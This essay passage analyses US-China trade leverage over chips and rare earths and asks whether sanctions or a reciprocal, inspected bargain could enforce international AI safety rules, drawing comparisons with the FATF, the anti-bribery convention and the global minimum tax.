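Farrell and Newman returned to their theory in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They argued that the United States was now having its own methods used against it. China had built its own export-control system and found a chokepoint in rare earths, they wrote, while Washington was weakening the agencies that understood these tools. Events over the following months largely matched their description.

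| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| May to July 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restriction | Agrees to speed up rare-earth exports |
| September and October 2025 | Issues the affiliates rule | Announces much wider controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and an earlier ban on other minerals |
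| November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends both suspensions to January 2027 |

Rare earths go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In May 2025, Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for about a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. A factory needs new magnets for every car, whereas a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has, so a Chinese embargo on rare earths can do damage sooner than a chip embargo. China has similar power over other minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

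China's October 2025 controls borrowed from American export rules. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports of materials used to make the most advanced chips.

The US affiliates rule applied export restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on certain American blacklists. Stakes add up, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would be covered, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. BIS modelled the test on the Treasury's sanctions and intended it to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. Washington suspended the rule, one of the export controls that most resembled its financial sanctions, in return for access to rare earths.

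The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but four days earlier BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, in line with the wider trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS can bring the rule back without further notice. China has also kept some of its leverage by retaining its general licensing requirements for the minerals and a ban on sales to the American military, according to a China specialist cited in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

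Retaliation has not stopped every new American control. Washington released the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the pause on its minerals ban. According to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers because of the new American restrictions, though other reports of the pause don't mention this.

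The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account included a promise of an "action plan" for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that the account did not mention AI chips. That week, Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell processors in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. At earlier meetings in 2026, the leaders had agreed to improve communication about AI risks. Neither side has announced a commitment to test or limit an AI system.

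Suppose the United States threatens to cut off China's supply of American chips unless China adopts an AI safety rule. In this example, which uses invented figures, the rule would cost China $20 billion a year and is worth $30 billion a year to the United States. Losing the chips would cost China $50 billion a year, while the lost sales would cost the United States $5 billion. If China couldn't retaliate, it should comply, because the rule would cost it less than losing the chips.

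Now suppose China can withhold minerals, which would cost the United States $40 billion a year. Carrying out the chip threat would then cost the United States $45 billion a year to secure a rule worth $30 billion, so China has good reason not to believe the threat. China's embargo would also cost China something, which makes its counter-threat less certain. Still, American chip leverage over China looks much weaker once the minerals are included.

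### The United States and China as targets

For most other countries, the difficulty is that this leverage wouldn't address the largest risks. If neither the United States nor China could be cut off, chip sanctions would constrain only countries that together account for less than a fifth of the AI compute added since 2022. Sanctions might stop a developer from moving to a lightly regulated country, but they wouldn't change how most frontier models are made.

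The FATF has a similar problem. In 2016, it gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying companies' real owners. Criminals could hide money behind anonymous American companies, as they could in places that the FATF had listed. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies to report their owners until January 2021, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

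The FATF has never grey-listed the United States. The country did well enough in other areas to stay outside the criteria for closer review, so favouritism alone doesn't explain this. But a listing would have had little force anyway. A bank in Frankfurt can drop a correspondent in a small country with weak company law, but it needs correspondents in New York to offer its customers ordinary dollar payments.

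American allies could in theory withhold chips from the United States, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Europe could more realistically put pressure on American developers through access to its market, though this would influence companies rather than Congress.

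A powerful state sometimes adopts a rule first and then wants other countries to follow. The United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials in 1977. Those companies complained that they were losing contracts to European rivals who could still pay bribes, and the US government spent years pressing other rich countries to agree to an anti-bribery convention, which they signed in 1997. Similarly, Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, three years before the FATF was founded. If Congress required American AI developers to test their models, those developers would have a commercial reason to want the same rule abroad, but it had passed no such law by the autumn of 2026.

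Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law, built that order into *Chips for Peace*, a proposal published by Lawfare in 2024. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build weapons. The United States and its allies would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate the development and use of frontier AI in their own countries.
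2. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
3. They would work together to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, including by controlling chip exports.

O'Keefe's plan is closer to the FATF than anything Washington has tried, because a government could gain access by regulating well and the members would accept the same duty. Pax Silica's language on access and on protecting technology already covers parts of the second and third commitments, but it promises pro-growth regulation instead of the first. O'Keefe's plan also depends on American consent, since no other member could make the United States keep the first commitment. The third commitment would run into the rare-earth problem if used against China.

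### A bargain between the two powers

Mutual dependence makes one-sided demands less credible, but it might support a reciprocal agreement. If both countries in the earlier example adopt the rule, each pays $20 billion a year to comply and gains $30 billion from the other's compliance. Each is $10 billion better off, so neither has to threaten the other to reach the agreement.

Each government would still be tempted to cheat, since secretly ignoring the rule would save it $20 billion a year until the other found out. If the agreement then collapsed, the cheater would lose $10 billion a year. If inspectors took one year to catch the cheating, two years of losses would cancel the gain, but if they took five years, cancelling it would take ten. A government that expected five years of cheating to give it a decisive military lead might not care about the later losses.

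A bargain would therefore depend on quick detection. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's at Horinger, but they can't tell what its chips are computing. So both governments would have to let inspectors or monitoring devices into some of their most valuable buildings. Neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of accepting that from the other.

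Wagman recognises that no government can credibly restrain its own companies if China or another major AI power doesn't accept a comparable commitment. She calls an understanding between Washington and Beijing "essential, but not sufficient", and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to turn it into lasting pressure. The other G20 members are large customers for American and Chinese AI, so together they would have some market power over both countries. But the G20 works by consensus and includes both powers, so either could block action against itself. Wagman also wants assessors to judge real-world outcomes, because technical requirements would go out of date within months. That would suit AI well, but it leaves open who would punish the United States for a bad result.

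An October 2026 article in IPS Journal cites the FATF mainly as proof that governments can create a new body quickly when a crisis alarms them. It supports a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency. As a model for the evaluations, it cites the 1997 anti-bribery convention, under which an independent technical body drafts a report on each country and the members approve it by "consensus minus one", so that the country under review can't block the report.

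Under that rule, the United States could not suppress a failing grade, and such a grade might embarrass it and give domestic critics something to cite. The article also notes that international banking standards work partly because the officials who negotiate them have similar jobs at home, while few countries have an AI ministry and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

The same article describes the 15% global minimum tax on large companies, agreed in 2021. To enforce the minimum, the agreement let other countries collect the difference if a company's home country taxed its profits at less than 15%. Trump withdrew American support on his first day back in office, and Republicans in Congress proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used this power against American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt companies with American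 parents from the tax, and Congress dropped the retaliatory measure.
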